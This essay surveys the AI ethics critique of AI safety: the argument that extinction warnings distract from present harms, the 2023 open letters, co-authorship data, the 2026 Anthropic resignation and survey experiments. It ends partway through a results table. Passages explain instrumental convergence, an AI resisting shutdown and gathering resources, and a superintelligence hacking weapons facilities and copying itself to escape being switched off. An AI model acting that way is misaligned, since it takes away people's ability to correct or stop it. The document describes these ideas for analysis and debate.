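# The fairness and power critique of AI safety, and its relation to criticism of longtermism

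## AI ethics, AI safety and how they came to disagree

The fairness and power critique of AI safety is a set of objections to research and campaigning on catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence. The critics mostly work on bias, labour, surveillance and corporate power. They argue that warnings about future disasters draw attention away from people AI systems harm now, that the AI safety field defines "safety" too narrowly, and that its warnings end up strengthening the companies it warns about. Many of them also reject longtermism, a position in moral philosophy that contributed to the field's development.

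Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety study what AI does to society and want the effects to be good, so an outsider can easily take them for one profession. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, took leave from the University of Texas in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In November of that year, he told an audience that he had until recently thought the two names were more or less synonymous, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other" (recounted in Häggström 2024, *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*).

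### What each community works on

AI ethics is the research and advocacy community concerned mainly with fairness, accountability, labour, surveillance and corporate power. It focuses mainly on present harms from AI systems, such as discrimination, wrongful arrest, the exploitation of data workers and intrusive surveillance. Häggström also lists deepfakes, intellectual property and AI's energy use among the field's concerns. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field's roots to critical theory, applied ethics and science and technology studies, which examines how institutions and interests shape technology. Researchers with this training tend to seek remedies through regulation or by involving affected people in design, as well as through changes to the code.

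*Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, is the field's standard example. They tested commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph of the face, compared error rates across skin tones and genders, and found by far the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. shewritesai, in the personal newsletter essay *Warnings Ignored*, gives the gap as up to 35 percent, which makes sense only as percentage points, since the systems were almost never wrong about lighter-skinned men. A later audit found a similar pattern in Amazon's Rekognition. According to The New Republic's *Who Gets a Say in Our Dystopian Tech Future?*, it mistook women for men 19 percent of the time, and darker-skinned women 31 percent of the time. Amazon, which was marketing Rekognition to police departments at the time, called the study misleading.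 A single accuracy score would have hidden the problem, because a system can do well on average while failing badly on one group.

AI safety is the research and policy community concerned mainly with loss of control over AI, catastrophic misuse and existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Roytburg and Miller trace it to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, and to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Dario Amodei and colleagues turned the philosophical worry into an engineering programme in 2016 with the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They named five problems:

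- side effects that the designer never wanted;
- reward hacking, where a system scores well on its measure of success without doing the job;
- supervision of systems whose work people cannot check in full;
- letting a system try things out without causing damage;
- keeping it reliable when conditions differ from those of its training.

The typical safety problem is an agent that pursues a goal its makers did not intend. In Bostrom's simplified example, a superintelligent machine maximises the number of paperclips and destroys humanity in the process. Häggström explains the reasoning through two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a very intelligent machine need not care about people. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different final goals call for the same intermediate steps, because an agent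 does better at nearly anything if it stays switched on, gathers resources and keeps its goal unchanged. An agent with the wrong goal would then resist shutdown and compete with people for resources, even though nobody had designed it to be hostile. Häggström grants that this is not a mathematical theorem, but he thinks it has withstood more than a decade of scrutiny. Alignment tries to prevent this outcome by making an AI system pursue the goals or values that people intend.

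Much of the money and staff for this work came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Many effective altruists hold some form of longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism is the further claim that far-future effects matter most in the most important decisions we face. Human extinction would prevent any future generations from living, which gives longtermists a reason to prevent it beyond the deaths of people now alive.

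AI safety and AI ethics researchers explain the same fault differently. Suppose a hiring system rejects qualified women. According to Roytburg and Miller, a safety researcher tends to diagnose a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher sees a system that has absorbed and spread an old inequity, and asks whose interests the objective served.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, trace the dispute partly to different estimates of one risk. Safety researchers generally think that continued progress will eventually produce agents that people cannot control, while ethics researchers generally think the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future. Spending on the problem therefore seems urgent to the first group and wasteful to the second. Bristow and colleagues also identify a difference in values. Safety work leans utilitarian and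 aims to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, whereas ethics work gives extra weight to those who carry the heaviest burdens now.

### The quarrel, 2020 to 2026

The first event concerned a paper about large language models rather than human extinction. In late 2020 Gebru was co-leading Google's ethical-AI team and had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?* with the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington and others. The "parrot" is a program that strings words together by probability without understanding what they mean. In a passage that Rolling Stone India quotes, the paper says that white supremacist and misogynistic views are "overrepresented in the training data" compared with their share in the general population, and that models trained on such text amplify them. Time summarises the charge as companies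 choosing speed over safety. "Safety" here has its everyday meaning, and Gebru is a founder of the community that now objects to how others use the word.

A manager asked Gebru to recant or take her name off the paper. By her account in The New Republic, she offered to remove her name if Google explained how it had reviewed the paper and set out a process for future reviews. If it did not, she would leave at a later date. Google promptly accepted what it called her resignation, but Gebru says it fired her. Within about a week, 1,604 Google employees and 2,658 outside supporters had organised on her behalf against "unprecedented research censorship". She went on to found the Distributed AI Research Institute, which works outside the large companies.

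The affair left a lasting distrust. A company had parted with a researcher over a paper about the risks of a technology it was building. When executives in the same industry later began to describe AI as a danger to humanity, people who remembered 2020 had little reason to believe them. Bristow and colleagues report a standing grievance in AI ethics that some researchers suffered professionally for raising algorithmic harms, often at companies that now invest in AI safety.

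In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. The letter cited *Stochastic Parrots*, and Gebru and her co-authors on that paper published a reply within days. They agreed with some of the proposals, such as watermarks that help people recognise synthetic media. But they accused the Institute of stoking fear about imaginary digital minds while ignoring exploited workers, data taken without permission and the concentration of power in a few hands. They blamed longtermism for this omission. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres use a broader term, TESCREAL, an acronym for seven ideologies, from transhumanism to longtermism, that they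 say drive the pursuit of artificial general intelligence. Roytburg and Miller list support for the 2023 moratorium among the things the two communities share, which is hard to reconcile with this reply.

Two months later, in May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Complaints then surged. The journal *Nature* made the distraction argument in the headline of an editorial, urging people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today. The AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker called existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". By contrast, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern machine learning who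 signed the statement, thought the possibility that machines might replace people as the most intelligent beings was more serious than discrimination by AI systems. He granted, though, that discrimination is happening now and that people need to confront it urgently.

Häggström collected such complaints and expected to find equal numbers on both sides. Instead, calls for the other side to give up public attention came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, and the safety researchers he spoke to rarely objected to the ethicists' actual work. He places himself on the safety side, which matters when interpreting his count. Bristow and colleagues found plenty of condescension from the safety side, including advocates who dismissed concerns about bias as "pet issues" or a squabble over status. Both observations can be true, because a group that already gets more attention seldom needs to ask the other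 to step back.

The dispute intensified again on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reproduces his posts, in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Employees had left AI companies with similar warnings before. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this time, key people who still worked at Anthropic agreed in public.

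Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* also reports that he considers the risk from present models low and fears superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves. The figure is one specialist's judgement, given without a calculation. It also concerns systems that nobody has yet built, the sort of risk that the ethics side calls speculative. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic team lead, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. He explained that developers continue because of commercial incentives and a belief that less responsible rivals would otherwise develop the technology first.

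The critics responded by asking why anyone should defer to these people. In an essay in the British magazine Prospect, Bender lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". According to the essay, interviewers treat industry insiders with awe and label everyone else "sceptics". Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warned in the same magazine that rules built around a "future fantasy" lose sight of where power lies. According to Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, Gebru similarly told CNN that talk of hypothetical autonomous machines and geopolitical rivalry draws attention away from discrimination, opaque decisions and the power of a few companies.

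Coxon himself complained about power in his posts. He objected to a gamble of this size starting from "a private company's Slack", and he thought a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities might prove necessary. He and the critics agree that the companies should not decide alone, though they disagree about what the companies are building.

### Measuring the distance

Open letters and interviews show how the most vocal members of each community behave, but they are a poor guide to whether the rest work together from day to day. Roytburg and Miller tried to find out by studying co-authorship. They gathered 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025 from twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and safety, and filtered them twice. The first pass kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, which they had compiled from surveys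 of each field. On a hand-labelled test set, this pass caught 91 percent of the safety papers and 80 percent of the ethics papers, but it also let in many irrelevant ones. They then used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to remove papers on other topics based on their titles and abstracts, which left 6,442 papers.

Roytburg and Miller labeled each paper by its keyword matches. A paper counted as pure safety if every match came from the safety list, pure ethics if every match came from the ethics list, and mixed if it had matches from both. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. They used the same rule to label authors based on their papers. They then dropped everyone with only one paper from the author network, which left 4,564 people.

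Their main finding is that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one community, compared with about half if specialists had paired off without regard to field. However, the figure seems to exclude every collaboration involving a mixed author, meaning someone who has used both fields' vocabularies in their own work. On that assumption, one can reproduce it exactly from the separate figures for safety researchers (73.5 percent) and ethics researchers (68.2 percent). Pure specialists in one field therefore seldom write with pure specialists in the other, but mixed authors make up 51 percent of the network.

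The second headline number needs more caution. In their abstract, Roytburg and Miller write that about 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the links between the communities, but the corresponding figure in their results is for authors. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors that join a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller assigned the safety and ethics labels at random over the same network, the share was still 86.4 percent. Most of the concentration arises because a few people in machine learning write with very many others, and those few would sit between almost any two groups in the network.

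A fairer measure of the distance between the two fields is how often a chain of at most five co-authorship links connects their researchers. Such a chain connects a safety researcher to an ethics researcher in 16.9 percent of pairs, compared with 21.5 percent under random labels, so the gap is real but modest. Pairs of ethics researchers are connected even less often, at 15.0 percent.

Keyword labels cannot show what a researcher cares about. The safety list includes "interpretability", "AI robustness" and "prompt injection", a way of smuggling instructions into a chatbot. An engineer who protects a customer-service bot against prompt injection would count as a safety researcher even if they had never thought about extinction. The study's safety community is therefore much broader than the group that signed the open letters, which is the group the critics disagree with.

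Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that people can read and cite one another for years without writing a paper together. Their corpus also omits journals, company reports and preprints, and they compare the two communities only with shuffled versions of the same network, not with another pair of neighbouring fields. Researchers in any specialty mostly write with colleagues in their own, so the 83.1 percent figure does not by itself show whether the two communities are in conflict or simply work on different problems.

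### Two labels for many views

Bristow and colleagues reject the division into two camps. They describe the camps as stereotypes that are worth knowing only because people argue as if they were real, and they also criticize the names. The claim that we have a duty to future people is an ethical one, so "ethics" fits longtermism as well as it fits fairness. Using "safety" only for extinction implies that a biased policing tool is not a safety problem for the people arrested because of it. The older terms, "near-term" and "long-term", are no better. Discrimination will persist for a long time, and Häggström would stop using "long-term" for a risk that many leading experts expect within the decade.

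The two communities also agree on more than their disputes suggest. According to Bristow and colleagues, both doubt that technology companies take responsibility seriously, and both support many of the same policy proposals. Opinions vary on other questions, including whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic, and whether openly released models are dangerous. A person's answer to one of these questions only weakly predicts their answers to the others.

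Kentaro Toyama of the University of Michigan studies technology and global development, and wrote a book against what he calls the cult of technology. In a September 2026 interview, WEMU's *W.K. Kellogg Professor at University of Michigan says AI threat to humanity* (2026), he nevertheless called an AI doomsday "definitely possible". He guessed that AI could already cause a disaster harming tens or hundreds of thousands of people, for instance through power grids or water supplies, and that one harming billions could be years or even months away. But he doubted that AI could easily kill everyone.

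Sara Hooker, a former Google researcher who co-founded the AI company Adaption, dismisses the risk of human extinction from AI outright in NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*. She worries that a slowdown would let a handful of large companies dictate the pace to everyone else, which is an argument about power from someone who builds AI for a living. The security experts in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* fit neither stereotype. They think the incidents already on record justify tighter oversight but not panic.

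Still, the people who wrote and answered the open letters of 2023 knew which side they were on, so describing their argument requires names for the sides. Below, "AI ethics" and "AI safety" refer to two communities, defined by what their members mainly work on, and one person can belong to both. Using these names does not imply a position on whether discrimination is a safety problem or extinction is an ethical one. "Present harms" replaces "near-term", and people such as Toyama and Hooker are described by their stated views rather than assigned a label.

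## The argument that existential risk distracts from present harms

The worry that warnings about extinction distract from present harms is older than the extinction statement of May 2023. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 interview study, a humanities scholar said that Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark tell "wonderful stories" about superintelligence, and that these stories make the subject easy to talk about but don't make it the greatest risk. The word "distraction" covers at least three different claims, and evidence that settles one may be irrelevant to the others.

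### Three claims under one name

The causal claim is that talk of extinction reduces the attention, money or legislation devoted to present harms. Proving it would require showing that present harms get less of these than they would have if nobody had talked about extinction. Researchers could, for instance, show warnings about extinction to one group of people and unrelated news to another, then ask both how much they worry about biased hiring software. Similar answers would count against the claim. A rise in attention to present harms since 2023 would not refute it, because attention might have risen faster without the warnings.

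The opportunity-cost claim is that the same effort would do more good if it went toward present harms. This could be true even if extinction research drew no attention away from those harms. A donor who has always funded extinction research and never considered wrongful arrests takes nothing away from the people arrested, but the money might still do more good if it were spent on preventing such arrests. Testing the claim means comparing what the next million dollars would achieve in each field, which depends on how bad the harm is, how likely it is, and how much the work would reduce it.

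The accountability claim is that describing AI systems as autonomous agents hides the people who build, sell and use them. It would gain support if people who heard such descriptions blamed companies less for the harm their products do, or if companies used them to escape liability. It would lose support if warnings of existential risk led people to demand more of the companies. The claim could hold even if attention and money were unlimited.

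### How the critics make the argument

The *Nature* editorial of June 2023 combined the causal claim with an accusation. In a reply, the philosopher Huw Price quotes its conclusion that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", whereas serious discussion of actual risks is. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), he also quotes its comparison of the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reads the editorial as proposing two mechanisms. The first is that the picture of an all-powerful machine makes nations race to build it, which brings companies investment, weakens the case for regulating them and raises the risk of war with AI weapons. The second is that this picture lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion and exclude others.

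Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, had complained a month earlier about who gets attention, pointing out that experts had warned about AI's present risks for many years before Geoffrey Hinton's fears made headlines.

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, the director of research at Timnit Gebru's institute, made their version of this argument in early 2024 in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They list harms including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. They argue that AI companies misdirect regulators with research reports that do not deserve to be called science. For example, OpenAI claimed that GPT-4 could solve problems absent from its training data, but nobody outside the company could check this because OpenAI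 would not describe the data. This is a fair criticism of how OpenAI reported on GPT-4 and a reason to distrust the company's claims, but it cannot show what later systems can do.

Meredith Whittaker argues that a focus on existential risk discounts the harm AI already does to less privileged people. Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes an interview in which she lists people whose existence AI already threatens or harms, among them low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people. Waiting for a threat that also includes the most privileged person in the world implies, she says, that threats to everyone else "don't matter until they matter for that most privileged person". A safety researcher can reply that extinction would kill the poorest too, and that nobody has to wait for it before acting on discrimination. But this does not explain why the heads of the leading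 AI companies signed a joint statement about extinction and never signed one about wrongful arrests.

Joy Buolamwini also criticises the focus on existential risk in her book *Unmasking AI* (2023). Swoboda and colleagues object that she does not distinguish between lethal weapons, the deaths of individuals and structural violence (the damage that unjust institutions do). They find similar looseness on the safety side, and propose using "existential risk" mainly for human extinction. This makes the debate easier to follow, but it sets aside the question of why a danger must threaten everyone to count as existential, which Whittaker raises when she calls marginalised people's existence threatened.

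### Finite attention

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine Noema in July 2023, gives the fullest account of how distraction might work. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, all AI researchers and one of them a vice president at Google, argue that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, and funders have to choose what to support. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a dramatic subject can draw the whole public's attention. The researchers conclude that making extinction a global priority takes attention and resources away from privacy, biased decisions, the effect of AI on workers and its misuse by authoritarian governments.

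Rules aimed at existential risk can also conflict with efforts to reduce present harms. Limiting the open release of models makes sense if the aim is to keep an autonomous AI from escaping human control, but Richards and colleagues warn that it could also make AI systems less transparent and protect monopolies. Researchers required to fill in a questionnaire about extinction might spend less time checking whether a model amplifies social biases.

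Warnings about extinction reduce attention to present harms only if extinction takes up more attention than the warnings add to AI as a whole. Richards and colleagues grant that talk of rogue superintelligence draws policymakers and the public to AI safety, but they do not estimate how much attention it adds. The effect probably differs from one resource to another. A legislature's calendar is close to fixed, while newspapers can print more about AI when readers want it, so the same warnings could delay a privacy bill and increase the coverage of privacy.

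Richards and colleagues add that prioritising extinction may impair work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". Limited time and attention cannot explain this asymmetry alone, since a month that a legislature spends on deepfakes is also a month it does not spend on superintelligence. The argument also needs the premise that work on known harms prevents extinction. Richards and colleagues support this premise by arguing that a rogue AI could not dispense with people until the economy ran without them, and could not kill on a large scale without weapons or the ability to manipulate someone into using them. Governments that restrict autonomous weapons and teach people to resist manipulation would therefore help prevent extinction even if they never discussed it.

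Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the checkpoints would work. A superintelligent system could acquire money and hack into weapons facilities without anyone granting it access, and it could copy itself before people tried to switch it off. They have more confidence that people could decide not to build such a system, but that requires people to recognise the danger in time and cooperate. No AI laboratory joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. If Swoboda and colleagues are right, preventing extinction requires some separate, deliberate work, which competes with work on present harms.

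### The argument after September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 brought extinction back into the news. Within a week, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI firms to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed, as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* (2026) reported. The critics who responded emphasized accountability more than *Nature* had in 2023.

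The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* accepts that the researchers' fears are more than fearmongering and calls AI the most dangerous technology since nuclear weapons. But it argues that speculation about machines out of control helps people avoid thinking about AI that obeys its masters. Its main example is Lavender, an AI tool that the Israeli army used to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza, according to 2024 reporting by the journalist Yuval Abraham. He reported that another system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked the people on the lists so that the army could bomb them in their homes, usually at night with their families present. On this account, the systems did what their users intended, so alignment, at least in the sense of making AI pursue its users' goals, would not have saved the families.

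The Nation also demands that governments nationalise AI companies and set up an international non-proliferation system. A writer can therefore take the catastrophe seriously and still make the accountability claim. The article also counts against a sweeping version of that claim, because in it fear of the technology leads to a demand for more control over its owners. Coxon, too, blamed two companies by name. A narrower version still holds, which is that warnings of this kind assign responsibility for a future disaster but may leave out responsibility for what people have already done with AI.

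In *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026), the writer Richard Seymour describes a language model as a fixed mathematical function with no inner life. When researchers say that it has a goal, he argues, they are describing a regularity in its output that its makers engineered. He accuses those who warn of extinction of treating this description as a real cause inside the machine, one that can produce further goals such as self-preservation. In his view, this hides the people involved by making their purposes look like the machine's own.

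Seymour's theory gives less reason to discount the risk than he suggests. He accepts that researchers may talk about a system's goals because doing so predicts its behaviour well in the circumstances they have tested. If it does, a system that regularly acts to avoid shutdown is dangerous whether or not anything inside it counts as a goal. A faulty thermostat can cause a house fire without having goals, and its manufacturer is still liable, so the accountability claim does not depend on Seymour's view of machine minds either.

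Gebru connects the claim to legal liability. In an interview with The Markup, she criticised journalists for treating language models as magical intelligent beings rather than human artefacts. In October 2026, after winning a Right Livelihood Award, she told Democracy Now! (*The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, 2026) that technology executives avoid discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". She argued that they instead market their products as superintelligent and lobby to police themselves so that nobody holds them liable under existing laws. One could check this by looking for cases in which a court or regulator excused a company because its system seemed to act on its own.

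Part of the autumn's dispute was about motive. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) argues against the idea that companies talk about extinction to keep plagiarism and water use out of the newspapers. He notes that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before joining the technology industry. This is good evidence against a plot, but a sincere warning can draw attention away from other subjects as easily as a cynical one. Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, and Richards and colleagues believed that most people who raised the alarm in 2023 were too.

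### The causal claim, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues put the distraction argument into formal terms so that they could test each step. They do not attribute the result to any one critic. In slightly shortened form, it runs:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment;
   - technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation;
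   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - political leaders focus their legislative proposals on possible future AI.
2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from addressing those harms.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument is sound if the premises are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

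They accept that investment rose. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. They think ChatGPT explains this more simply, since its release both attracted investors and frightened people about where AI was heading. Extra money could in any case pay for work on both kinds of harm. The explanation is plausible, but ChatGPT could have caused most of the boom while talk of godlike machines added to it, and they offer no estimate that would rule this out.

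They also accept that executives are prominent in policy debates, and that those who push for self-regulation could distract from present harms. But tobacco and energy executives dominated policy in their fields while playing down risks, which suggests that executives' influence depends more on wealth and power than on their message. Nick Clegg's case supports their point. As Meta's president of global affairs, he used the distraction argument himself, dismissing speculation about future AI and saying that current problems deserved full attention. *Nature*'s editors could still reply that talk of extinction gives already powerful people another claim to be heard.

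The evidence on whether companies use existential risk to distract from present harms is limited on both sides. Swoboda and colleagues cite Google, which took Gemini's image feature offline in 2024 and whose chief executive called its biased and inaccurate images "unacceptable". They also cite whistleblowers who accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to keep employees from reporting safety risks to regulators, and they interpret this as an attempt to suppress discussion of all harms. But a company can silence its staff while its chief executive signs a statement about extinction, as OpenAI's Sam Altman did. Swoboda and colleagues also argue that frightening the public would be a risky strategy for companies because it invites regulation now.

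As evidence about politicians, they cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. These examples show that leaders did not abandon present harms, but they do not rule out that efforts to address those harms lost resources to work on catastrophic risk. The vetoed bill had already taken some of the legislature's time, which is one of the resources Richards and colleagues worry about.

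Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise, arguing that attention is not always zero-sum and that concern about extinction may increase interest in other risks. They concede that the four effects could cause some distraction. Removing bias from training data, for instance, may not help prevent extinction, so the two goals sometimes require different work. Overall, they judge the argument "largely unsupported".

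That verdict is reasonable for the argument as they wrote it, but the reconstruction makes the critics' task unnecessarily hard. It lists four effects together, whereas a critic needs only one that draws attention away. Much of the reply is also that nobody has shown causation, which leaves the causal claim unproven rather than refuted. Experiments such as those in Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, can test it more directly than examples from California or Google.

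One author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the answer. The others work at universities, a business school and a military academy. Uuk's affiliation is a reason to check the choice of examples, which make up most of the paper's evidence, but it does not affect whether the logic is sound.

The accountability claim is almost absent from the reconstruction. Opportunity cost comes up in another argument that Swoboda and colleagues examine. According to this argument, most AI disasters would require human carelessness or malice, which we already have reason to reduce, so there is little need to spend much on AI takeover scenarios. They reply that nobody has shown why people should not do both, and that we may have to study a takeover to learn which human failings would lead to it. Their reply supports spending something on extinction risk but does not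 establish how much a funder should spend.

### Large stakes and low probabilities

Safety researchers often reply that people can worry about both existential risk and present harms. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) made this case in *Time*, and *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) answered the *Nature* editorial within weeks. Richards and colleagues had anticipated the reply, arguing that if attention is finite, people must still decide how to divide it. Price and Connelly therefore need a reason to give extinction some of that attention even if it is unlikely.

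His reason is a rule of risk management, which he calls "big bang, low bar". The more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Criminal courts apply a similar idea when they demand strong proof from the prosecution, because convicting an innocent person does such serious harm. Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but the physicist Richard Feynman found that its engineers estimated the risk at about 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. Price takes this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that could kill eight billion.

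In his view, *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to be that certain. Anyone who wants to set the danger aside has to show that the chance of being wrong is small enough, given the stakes.

The rule has an obvious problem, which is that it seems to justify attention to any threat if the imagined harm is large enough. Philosophers call an extreme version Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands your wallet and threatens a harm so vast that even a minute chance of it seems to justify handing it over. Richards and colleagues compare the case for prioritising extinction with Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If an outcome is treated as infinitely bad, any probability above zero makes it outweigh everything else. They note that societies do not set priorities this way. Governments spend relatively little on preventing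 an asteroid impact that could wipe out humanity, because one is so unlikely.

Price calls the objection reasonable but answers that decision-makers should rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, and that the probabilities those people claim for AI are "very far from tiny". Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10 percent or more.

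These answers save the rule by making it depend mostly on the experts. The size of the disaster no longer distinguishes AI from any other frightening story, so the distinction has to rest on the credibility of the people who supply the estimates. Bender's complaint about how the news constructs expertise is aimed at this step. Price's rule can also support the other side. If *Nature*'s editors are right that talk of all-powerful AI feeds an arms race, that talk carries a small chance of a terrible war, which by the same reasoning also deserves consideration.

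Price disagrees with the Noema essay by Richards and colleagues less than the two titles suggest. Price argues against dismissing existential risk from AI. Richards and colleagues accept some research on that risk and object only to ranking it with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

### Where probability decides

The critics' own reasoning often depends on how likely extinction is. Richards and colleagues call extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely", and describe their checkpoints as red flags that would show when it might need priority. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) asks whether the people who signed the extinction statement think existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. It says that if they do, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. If those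 leaders don't, that is weak evidence that they don't believe the risk is real, since, as Seymour notes, developers tell themselves that worse people would build the technology if they stopped. But the challenge assumes that extinction risk would take priority if it were likely enough.

The comparison depends heavily on how likely extinction is. Suppose, for illustration, that a sum of money could either save 10,000 people from present harms or reduce the probability of extinction by a hundredth, for example from 10 percent to 9.9 percent. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, the second option would save 8 million lives on average if the chance of extinction is 10 percent, but only 80 if it is one in a million. The two options are equal when the chance is 1 in 8,000.

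The result also depends on whether the work succeeds. If the money reduced the probability of extinction by only a millionth of its value, it would be better spent on present harms even if extinction were otherwise certain. Richards and colleagues raise this doubt, saying that predicting a superintelligence's tactics offers no concrete way to stop it. Whittaker might reject the calculation because it gives no extra weight to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* holds that the real counter-argument concerns the framing rather than the probabilities. That is largely right for the accountability claim, because the army that used Lavender is responsible for what it did, whatever the chance of extinction.

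In the rest of the dispute, people's estimates of the risk matter more than their values. A fire alarm takes attention away from a meeting, but people call it a distraction only if they think there is no fire. Similarly, even if someone proved that talk of extinction had displaced a privacy law, people could still disagree about whether the tradeoff was bad. Two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, or both at one in a million, would mostly agree on whether it was.

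## What has been measured about distraction

In 2023, critics and defenders of AI safety mostly argued about distraction without data. Since then, researchers have tested the causal claim on survey respondents. Search records, foundation grants and legislation provide more evidence, although it is harder to infer causes from them.

### Public opinion

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, conducted the most thorough test. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people, dividing the participants in each into four groups. Three groups read five headlines, each with a short introductory text. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about present harms, which Hoes and Gilardi call "immediate risks", and the third about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi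 used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, present harms and benefits. The experiments used three main measures:

- capability, meaning how likely AI is to cause a problem or be capable of causing it;
- likelihood, meaning how likely the problem is to occur within ten years;
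- impact, meaning how significant the problem would be if it did occur.

Study 1, with 3,000 Americans, used only the capability measure. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this measure might mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it is. In Study 2, with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, they asked about likelihood and impact separately. In Study 3, with 4,800 Americans, they used all three measures to check the earlier results.

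They registered 69 hypotheses before collecting the data, so they could not choose one afterwards to fit the results. With that many tests, a few differences will look real by chance, so they also report P values adjusted for the number of tests. A P value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its P value is below 0.05. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average rating of present harms, with the adjusted P value in brackets.

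| Measure of present harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
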